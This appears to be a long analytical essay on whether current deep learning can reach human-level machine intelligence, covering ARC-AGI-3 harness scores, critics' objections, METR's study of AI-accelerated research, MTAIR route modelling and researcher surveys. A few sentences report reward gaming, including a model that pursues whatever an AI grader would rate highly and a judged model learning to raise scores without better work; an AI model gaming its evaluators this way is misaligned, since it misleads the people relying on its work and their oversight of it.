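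Models have also done more than pass exams. Genewein and colleagues list a machine-made proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These are large achievements, but a proof can be checked line by line and a converted program can be tested. Current methods could keep succeeding at such tasks and still fail at work where nobody learns the right answer for years.

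### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored in the low single digits when it appeared in March 2025, but within a year Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must explore, work out the goal and plan. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took.

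GPT-6 Astra has two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its history and carries out its actions. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort:

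| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, which is the fairest estimate of what the new model contributed.

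The same features had already helped the older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest history once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and Sol produced a sixth as much output.

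Better memory raised both models' scores, and the better model scored higher with or without it. The two effects don't simply add up, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. Astra's 62.7% was higher than the 48% that OpenAI estimated the average human tester would score on the public games. The human estimate is that low because a player who finishes a game still loses points for making many wasted moves.

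ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and 62.7% is the right figure for comparing developers. For judging whether current methods can lead to HLMI, 99.9% may be more relevant, because stored reasoning and summaries are ordinary improvements that OpenAI already uses in its products. A harness with game-specific rules written by engineers would be different, because its score would reflect how well people had understood the games.

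### World models

Yann LeCun objects that language models predict words when they should predict the consequences of actions, and that text carries too little information about the physical world. He also argues that if each generated word has an independent chance e of making an answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n words stays right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% after 1,000 words and about one in 22,000 after 10,000.

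The physical part has some support. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long workflows. The mathematical part has held up less well. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are irrecoverable, so it doesn't apply to a system that can notice and repair them. METR's original study attributed longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

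Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. No engineer had designed a world model for it, yet it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow. In a separate test where it could run code, it tackled a maze game by writing one program for navigation, another for combat, a third for moving patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

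The games are deterministic and closed-ended, so this is weak evidence about planning in a factory or a negotiation, but recent results have weakened the claim that language models can't build and use world models at all. Even if LeCun is right, current deep learning could still produce HLMI, because it includes his joint-embedding models.

### Reliability and abstraction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks learn statistical patterns and apply general rules unreliably outside the range of their training data. He thinks scale makes these failures rarer but does not remove their cause. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

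His best evidence is that AI systems fail in ways that people with the same skills would not. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged", meaning they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Newer models have the problem too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reported that it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and that it tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's judgement, not a controlled test, but he says most of the feedback he saw was negative.

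A test of long, realistic jobs gave similarly poor results. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields and gives agents up to eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, and the marking may also partly explain the zeros in law. The 14 start-ups that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have a reason to show that models need more of it.

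Defenders of current methods can answer that reliability is improving too. METR says its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. But the 80% horizon is much shorter. Naam reads Mythos Preview's as about four hours, compared with 16 hours at 50%. Those two points imply a β of 1, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR warns that it has too few suitable tasks to measure that horizon accurately, so this is only a rough guide to how far it falls below the headline 50% figure.

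The objection about abstraction is much weaker now, because research mathematics and Astra's symbolic notes are hard to explain as matching familiar patterns. Of the objections on this list, the one about reliability has held up best, at least for work that has no automatic check.

### Efficient learning

In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this view, skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. By this definition, a program that needs millions of attempts to learn a game is less intelligent than a child who learns it in minutes, even if the program ends up playing better.

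This objection led to a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that AI would need substantially more actions than people, even on games it could solve. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline. In the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and averaged about half as many.

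One could reply that Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and had an unknown amount of practice on puzzles, while the human testers had only ordinary experience. Astra's runs on the semi-private games also cost much more, between about $17,000 and $50,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

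HLMI's definition limits how much this matters, because it doesn't restrict how much training a machine can have beforehand. A system that needed vast training and then learned each new job in a day would qualify. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the real world is more open-ended than its games, but Chollet's objection is now a much weaker reason to expect current methods to fail.

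### Experience

Rich Sutton is sceptical of large language models, although many people cite his bitter lesson in support of them. He argues that they imitate what people write instead of learning from what happens when they act, and that without a goal in the world, a system has nothing against which to check its predictions about its own actions. He thinks real intelligence needs an agent that learns continually from its own experience.

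The success of reinforcement learning supports Sutton, because models became much better at coding and mathematics once they learned from the results of their own attempts. It also weakens his objection, because developers added this training to language models that had already learned by imitation, which turned out to be a useful start.

The remaining part of the objection concerns feedback. A program can check within seconds whether a model's code runs. A scientist who picks a research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good one, and even then may not know why it failed. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review cites choosing a research direction as a task where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, and METR's November results are consistent with that. Developers might find a good substitute for slow feedback, such as a model trained to judge the work, but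 the model being judged can learn to get higher scores without doing better work.

### The limits of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later he described a move from an age of scaling to an age of research, and said that models still generalise much worse than people. He expects that scaling up the same methods will stop producing worthwhile gains, but he didn't say that neural networks are a dead end.

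Progress since then has partly followed this account. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still help. Overall progress did not pause during the switch to new techniques.

A more exact version of the worry concerns reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a budget that quadruples each year. If its share rises to 50% over two years, its computation grows 800-fold, because its share grows 50-fold and the budget grows 16-fold. After that, its share can at most double, so further growth has to come mainly from a bigger budget.

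The slowdown had not clearly arrived by late 2026. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data that autumn, saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would become a major obstacle in the following 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in the conclusion. Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Recent results are evidence against progress stalling soon, but they can't rule out a stall after four more years and a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute.

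### Learning on the job

A model with frozen parameters doesn't get better at a job by doing it, whereas an employee learns over months which colleagues to ask, which figures are unreliable and what the boss wants. If HLMI requires this kind of learning, a model that starts each assignment from the same state may always resemble METR's freelancer, however clever it becomes.

On ARC-AGI-3, Sol could hardly learn a game when its past reasoning was deleted. Its score nearly tripled when the reasoning was restored as text, although its parameters never changed. Notes and summaries can therefore replace some of the learning that people do by updating their brains, at least for a few hours.

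No one knows whether frozen models can keep learning new things for months. A growing file of notes can record a fact about a customer, but it may not be able to store a new skill, just as a person can't learn the violin from written instructions. Developers can also retrain a model on its recent work and release it again, which is clumsy but requires no new ideas. Astra's results have weakened the claim that frozen models can't learn anything new, but they don't show whether a frozen model would be noticeably better at a job in its sixth month than in its first. Testing that would be more useful than running another set of short games.

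### AI systems that do AI research

The evidence about AI-led research could show whether AI is making present methods improve faster, and whether it can supply the ideas that critics think are missing.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

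On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the central estimate is that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with a steady rate broken only by one jump at Claude Mythos, though the public models alone could fit that pattern, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

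Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version of the same document. Anthropic's staff gave far larger numbers in informal polls, and those with the newest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

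METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to greater spending and other inputs. Both claims can be true, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without its final training runs growing any faster. If Imas and Garicano are right, AI itself contributed less to the acceleration than METR guessed.

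More important for the missing-idea question, Anthropic's research still advances mainly through people who use AI as an assistant. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A doubling of speed is therefore good evidence that AI helps people extend current methods, but much weaker evidence that it could invent a replacement.

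OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate when working alone on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

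Naam uses these figures against the optimistic forecasts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply tasks dozens of times longer. Part of this gap comes from a problem METR had warned about, which is that its task times come from outsiders, who are much slower than people who know the project.

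Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's numbers gives a rough check, if the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) is taken as the typical task length. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 130 in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's curve rests on just two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder or vaguer work as they came to trust them. Yet the pattern fits Marcus's objection, since agents now succeed at many more long tasks but the length of task that people can hand over without checking has hardly changed.

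### How far the scores go

All these arguments about speed assume a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists. A thermometer has one, because each degree is the same amount of extra heat, but a benchmark can only show that one model is better than another. On any test, Lewis writes, "one small step in score could mean a giant leap for capability", and a large step in score could also mean a small gain. Time horizons are measured in hours, but going from one hour to two may require a different gain in ability than going from 100 to 200. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't establish that AI will be able to do a year's work by a particular date.

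His criticism applies to sceptics as well. Scores of zero in law and 12% on long jobs don't show that models are far from competent. If a task has twenty steps and all of them must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task from 12% to 82%.

Critics named several things that large networks supposedly could not do, such as learning an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, and ordinary improvements then produced systems that did them. This order of events favours current methods, and it doesn't depend on a scale. It gives us reason to expect further success, and to distrust any argument that today's methods are incapable in principle of something that nobody has tested for long. It isn't proof, because developers work hardest on the abilities they can measure, so the benchmarks that systems have beaten cover those abilities more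 than judgement, trustworthiness or years of learning in one job.

The useful evidence about those abilities would come from repeating the same hard test. In 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If next year's models, with perhaps ten times the effective compute, design several that METR uses, the case for current methods will be considerably stronger. Three more years without a useful one would be the lack of progress that the sceptics predict.

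## Putting probabilities on the routes

A funder calculating the value of a safety agenda needs a probability for each route to HLMI. The evidence on current methods covers only one route, and its chance of reaching HLMI first also depends on how fast the others advance. MTAIR's route-by-route method can supply these probabilities.

### The earliest route wins

A single run of MTAIR's calculation has four steps:

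1. Draw a possible future for computing hardware. The computation available to an HLMI project in any year is its budget divided by the price of computation.
2. For each route, draw the computation it needs and find the first year in which a project could afford it.
3. For each route, draw the year in which researchers have everything else it needs, such as training data, brain scans or an understanding of how the mind learns.
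4. Take the later of those two years as the route's arrival date. HLMI arrives on the earliest of the routes' dates.

If H is the year the hardware is ready and S the year the software is ready, then for each route r:

T(r) = max(H(r), S(r))

and HLMI arrives at the smallest T(r). The computer repeats the calculation with new draws. If deep learning has the earliest date in 5,500 runs out of 10,000, its probability of coming first is 55%.

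MTAIR sets the starting budget at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. Spending then keeps rising quickly for an uncertain number of years, after which it grows with the world economy. A large government project would raise the budget to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, comparable to the Apollo and Manhattan projects. The price of computation falls quickly until progress on conventional chips runs out. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast it falls after that. All the routes draw on the same supply of hardware, a simplification that MTAIR's members acknowledged. A chip designed for neural networks might be poor at simulating neurons.

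Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates biases the forecast towards early arrival. Suppose two routes will both arrive in 2050, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. The earlier estimate is then 2040 three times out of four and 2060 otherwise, so it averages 2045. Taking the latest date, as for a route that needs both hardware and software, biases the forecast towards late arrival. If both will be ready in 2050 and the estimates have the same errors, the later estimate averages 2055.

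MTAIR's members noted both biases but did not know which was larger and corrected neither. There is no reason to expect them to cancel. With seven independent routes instead of two, the earliest estimate would average about 2040, while most routes have only a few requirements that could push their dates back. Shared errors would shrink both biases, since a mistake about hardware prices moves every route's date in the same direction.

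The uncertainty in each estimate also affects which route is likely to arrive first. Suppose a modeller is sure that one route will arrive in 2045, but knows so little about another that she gives it even odds of 2035 and 2065. The second route has the later average date, 2050, yet it arrives first in half the runs. A route can therefore get a high probability of arriving first just because little is known about it.

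### Compute anchors and effective horizon length

The hardware requirements come from MTAIR's five compute anchors. Four are adapted, with small changes, from Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, and MTAIR added the fifth, which is based on benchmark scores.

The human lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly 6 × 10^23 operations over 18 years. MTAIR adjusts the lifetime figure for the head start that evolution gives people, and a modeller might base that adjustment on how much more slowly today's systems learn than people do. Cotra's evolution anchor was about 10^41 operations, about 17 orders of magnitude above the unadjusted lifetime figure, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor.

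The genome anchor and the neural network anchor share a formula:

training computation = D × B × k × h

D is the number of data points the network needs. It depends on the number of parameters, through scaling laws that researchers have measured on existing networks. The genome anchor sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, which is arguably the code for human intelligence. The neural network anchor uses the number of parameters at which a network would use about as much computation as a brain. B is the brain's computation per second, and k adjusts for how efficient engineered systems are compared with natural ones.

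The last term, h, is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it generally takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Subjective time is measured in computation, so one subjective second is the work a brain does in a second (adjusted by k), however fast the computer runs. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but an improvement in how a system chooses research projects might not show for months. MTAIR suggests seconds to years for the neural network anchor, and something closer to an animal generation for the genome anchor.

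Suppose a network of fixed size needs 10^13 data points and B × k is 10^15. Training it takes 10^28 operations if the horizon is one second, about 10^33 if it is one day, and about 3 × 10^35 if it is one year.

It is unclear whether the horizon grows in proportion to task length. MTAIR's members compared a 10-page book with a 1,000-page one. The long book might take 100 times as long to write, but someone who can write the short one already has most of the necessary abilities, and learning to write the long one presumably doesn't take 100 times as much training. If the amount of training needed grows more slowly than task length, the genome, neural network and benchmark anchors could all be much lower. MTAIR has a box for this disagreement but had not worked out how to calculate the result in that case.

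The benchmark anchor relies on deep learning overcoming its remaining problems, such as abstract reasoning, without a break in the trend. Its weight also depends on whether human-level scores on current benchmarks would amount to HLMI. Models now score almost perfectly on some very hard benchmarks but fail most of the long, realistic jobs in GDPx, so a modeller should give this anchor little weight unless its benchmarks include such jobs.

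### Settings for a believer and a sceptic

Someone who believes in deep learning would give most weight to the lifetime anchor and reject the hard paths hypothesis that few environments reward general intelligence. They would then expect HLMI soon after a project could match the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, plus some extra to make up for what evolution gives a newborn.

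A sceptic could accept a strong form of the hard paths hypothesis, in which current methods would work with the right data but nobody will assemble it. Or she could put most of the weight on the evolution anchor and then raise that anchor, because gradient descent may get stuck where evolution did not, for example if a system finds ways to score well that don't lead to further progress. Evolution may also have been extraordinarily lucky to produce human intelligence at all, which would be another reason to raise the anchor.

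All three settings delay deep learning, but their effects on the other routes differ. The hard paths hypothesis and evolutionary luck also delay evolutionary algorithms. A penalty for getting stuck doesn't affect evolutionary algorithms but does delay hybrids, because MTAIR calculates their hardware needs from the deep learning figure. Someone like Marcus, who expects symbolic methods to fix what neural networks do badly, would therefore have to cancel the penalty with the model's separate adjustment for hybrids. None of the three settings affects the brain-like and neuromorphic routes, which take their hardware estimates from the lifetime anchor.

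The anchors cannot represent the view that deep learning lacks something no amount of computation can provide. Every anchor gives a finite hardware requirement, which will eventually be met unless hardware progress stops first. A sceptic who holds this view must either enter an absurdly large number or attribute the problem to data. It would be clearer to give the route a separate probability of working at all, and to estimate a date only for the cases in which it works.

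### How Cotra's anchors have fared

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of around 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to see training with short horizons as more promising. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, reports that forecasting models based on computing trends now give central estimates in the 2030s. These revisions suggest that the 2020 forecast was too late, but they can't confirm it, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

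Some of the inputs are easier to check. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that it falls to one third each year, which means halving about every eight months. Over six years, the faster rate reduces the requirement by roughly 90 to 180 times as much as Cotra's. Researchers measure such gains on tasks that models can already do, so the gain for HLMI might be smaller. Even so, correcting Cotra's assumption favours deep learning over other routes, whereas cheaper hardware would have helped several routes at once.

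The plain lifetime figure, by contrast, now looks too low. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than 30 times the computation in a human upbringing. Neither GPT-4 nor the larger models that followed are HLMI. Someone could still defend the lifetime anchor by multiplying it by several thousand to account for the head start that evolution gives a newborn, but can no longer claim that matching the computation in an upbringing is enough.

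Training on long horizons now looks less necessary than it did in 2020. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, though language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting one word fragment at a time. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks adds to the cost, but no developer has had to pay for day-long feedback on trillions of data points. This is good evidence for the low end of the neural network anchor on tasks with clear success criteria. Long-horizon training could still be expensive for work whose results take years to appear, and few tests cover such work.

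### The chance of a method nobody has thought of

MTAIR got its 9% yearly chance of a new method by counting six new methods between 1956 and 2021. Its members called the approach naive and invited alternatives, but thought other reasonable ways of counting would usually give a number within a factor of two of theirs.

Even if everyone agrees on the count, six new methods in 65 years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they turn up at random at a constant rate, that rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20% a year. The rate may not be constant, though. Alan Turing compared machine learning with evolution in 1950, before the period begins, and Frank Rosenblatt was building neural networks before 1960. If most of the ideas came early, the present rate is lower than 9%. If the rate depends on the number of researchers, it is probably higher, because the field is much larger now,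 and help from AI systems could raise it further.

The years since 2021 don't settle the matter. MTAIR's estimate of 9% a year implies a 38% chance of at least one new method in the five years to 2026, and a 62% chance of none. Reasoning models are the most obvious candidate for a new method, but they are still current deep learning.

More importantly, 9% is the chance that someone thinks of a new method, which is much higher than the chance that the method produces HLMI. MTAIR needs a separate estimate for that. Its members considered using the average chance for the other routes, possibly after a delay of about 20 years for the new method to mature. With that delay, a method invented in 2027 could not produce HLMI before about 2047, so the catch-all would add almost nothing to the chance of HLMI in the next two decades, however often researchers had new ideas. Deep learning took decades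 to mature, but a method that could run on existing data centres might need much less time. A funder who worries about a surprise route should therefore think more about the delay than about the 9%.

### What researchers say about the route

The most widely quoted survey is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) and received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and roughly a fifth were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

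News reports differed in how they described the question. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) kept the phrase "current approaches". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents had rejected scaling large language models, which is a narrower claim. The 76% may also not be a share of all 475, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

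A share of respondents is also different from a probability. Suppose the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance on average, and everyone else gave it 70%. The average would be 32%, which is sceptical but far from dismissive. Respondents also answered before reasoning models made their largest gains. To move from 32% in early 2025 to 60%, a funder would need about three independent results, each one and a half times as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. Mastering one mathematics benchmark might be one such result, but mastering three would not count as three independent results, because a single improvement in training could raise all the scores.

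AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered chose at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* took the survey as support for combining neural networks with a large share of older methods. But it is hard to know what "half symbolic" means for a real machine. For AlphaProof and its proof checker, the percentage would depend on whether one counted lines of code, computation or contribution to the result.

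A smaller survey asked more directly about the route. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings from AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums. Respondents rated 47 possible conditions, three of them about the paradigm. The averages were:

| Condition | Average likelihood rating |
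|---|---|
| Current machine learning can scale up to advanced, general abilities, possibly including AGI | 0.50 |
| High-level systems require an entirely new paradigm | 0.60 |
| Current methods are on the right track but need something more | 0.72 |

Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition on its own, after some had objected that the conditions overlapped. The three ratings add up to 1.82, so they can't be probabilities of competing outcomes. Dividing each rating by the total gives 27%, 33% and 40%. But the condition with the highest rating includes additional learning techniques, many of which would count as ordinary improvements to deep learning. The deep learning route therefore gets between 27% and 67%, depending on how much of that 40% is counted towards it.

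The same study shows how hard it is to combine route and timing when they have been rated separately. Kilian and colleagues scored a pair of conditions by averaging their ratings. HLMI within 20 years had a rating of 0.42, but an entirely new paradigm together with HLMI within 20 years would score 0.51. This can't be a joint probability, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The average may help build scenarios, which was the study's purpose, but a funder can't use it as a forecast.

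Most later forecasts concern dates. Sarma and colleagues identify the limits of current approaches as one of the main reasons for disagreement about AGI, but the headline forecasts they compare are of years. They note that the median forecast for HLMI in Grace and colleagues' survey moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents could have become more confident in deep learning, or they could have come to expect HLMI sooner by every route, and the two explanations have different consequences for safety research.

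### What counts as a current approach

Two researchers who agree about how HLMI will be built can still answer the AAAI question differently, partly because they may interpret "scaling" differently. In the strict sense, scaling means using the same method with more computation and data, while MTAIR's route also allows ordinary improvements. Genewein and colleagues define the current paradigm as pretraining large networks on human data, then fine-tuning them and freezing their parameters. They expect human-level AGI to require some "evolutions" of that paradigm. If they interpreted "scaling" strictly, they would have to answer that scaling alone is unlikely to work, even though many of those evolutions would count as current deep learning in MTAIR.

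The word "current" is also ambiguous. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes three camps. Some researchers think existing architectures may need only more computation, data and better training. Others keep the architecture but add longer reasoning and reinforcement learning. A third group thinks the foundation has to change so that agents learn by acting in environments and testing their predictions there. The paper argues that all three camps have misidentified the bottleneck.

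The table gives plausible answers for people with different views:

| What the respondent thinks HLMI needs | Will scaling current approaches be enough? | Is it MTAIR's deep learning route? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of today's models | Yes | Yes |
| Much more reinforcement learning on reasoning | Yes or no | Yes |
| Networks that learn a world model from video | Probably no | Yes |
| Neural networks with a large hand-built symbolic part | No | No |
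| The brain's own learning algorithm | No | Usually no |

Someone who expects neural networks trained by gradient descent to succeed can therefore still answer "no" to the survey question. For a funder who wants to know whether tools for inspecting networks will still be useful, that respondent belongs with those who answered "yes". The 76% figure is better evidence that researchers expect new ideas than that they expect a different kind of system.

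### How the odds change with the date

The calculation below uses made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that current deep learning is enough for HLMI. If it is enough, it produces HLMI at a rate of 0.2 a year. This means that, if HLMI hasn't already arrived, the chance of deep learning producing it in any short period is 0.2 times the length of the period in years. All other routes together produce HLMI at a rate of 0.03 a year, whether or not deep learning is enough.

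If deep learning is enough, it competes with the other routes and comes first in 0.2 ÷ 0.23, or 87%, of cases. Its overall chance of coming first is therefore 0.6 × 0.87, which is about 52%. The chance that it has come first by year t is:

0.6 × (0.2 ÷ 0.23) × (1 − e^(−0.23t))

and the chance that HLMI has arrived by any route is:

0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.23t)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.03t))

Dividing the first expression by the second gives deep learning's share of the cases in which HLMI has arrived by then. The same method works for later periods:

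| HLMI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Share in which deep learning comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 47% | 77% |
| After 5 to 15 years | 26% | 57% |
| After more than 15 years | 27% | 6% |
| At any time | 100% | 52% |

The overall figure of 52% doesn't apply to any single period in the table. Deep learning accounts for most of the early cases because it is fast when it works. If 15 years pass without HLMI, the most likely explanation is that deep learning doesn't work, and the delay alone lowers the chance that it is sufficient from 60% to about 7%, even if no experiment has failed.

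How much the odds change depends on the rates. If deep learning, when it is enough, would produce HLMI at a rate of only 0.05 a year, its share is 49% within five years and 26% after fifteen. The wait is then weaker evidence against deep learning, because success was likely to take a long time anyway. A constant rate is also unrealistic if the main obstacle is hardware that nobody can afford for another decade. The early years without HLMI would then provide little evidence against deep learning, and its odds would start to fall later.

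The other routes might also speed up if deep learning fell short but became good at AI research. If their arrival rate is 0.1 a year instead of 0.03 whenever deep learning isn't enough, deep learning still comes first in 52% of cases overall. But its share of arrivals within five years drops to 63%, and its share of arrivals after fifteen years rises to 15%. Two funders could therefore agree on the 52% and still disagree about what kind of machine to expect in 2030.

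Timing and route therefore have to be estimated together. Combining a date from one survey with an opinion about current approaches from another ignores the connection between them. A forecaster who expects AGI within four years, as some leaders of AI companies do, almost certainly expects it to come from deep learning, because whole brain emulation would need scanning technology and neuroscience that nobody has. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2070 should give much more weight to the other routes, unless she thinks deep learning will work only after decades of further hardware growth.

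A better survey would ask each respondent to divide 100 points among the cells of a grid, with routes as rows, periods as columns and an extra column for "never". It would have to define each route, for example by specifying whether a network with a learned world model counts as deep learning. A funder can fill in the same grid and use the column for the years in which the research she funds would matter, instead of applying one set of route probabilities to every date.

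## Safety agendas that rest on current deep learning

Most alignment researchers study systems much like the ones AI companies already sell. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the classic argument for doing so in November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and he thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

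### The case for prosaic alignment

Christiano gave prosaic AGI a chance of more than 10% and thought that even this was enough to make it a priority. He did not claim that it was the most likely outcome.

One reason was that the work could begin at once. Researchers in 2016 could already write a program that might become a superhuman reinforcement learner, given enough hardware and tuning, but they had no program, even in outline, that would make such a system pursue human values. Building the AI would settle many details, such as the network's architecture, but Christiano didn't expect those details to show how to do this. He also argued that researchers could gain only a limited amount by waiting. If the right approach to alignment depends entirely on one unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability p, researchers who assume that possibility now will be right with probability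 p. Knowing the answer in advance could therefore make their work at most 1/p times as efficient, or four times if p is a quarter.

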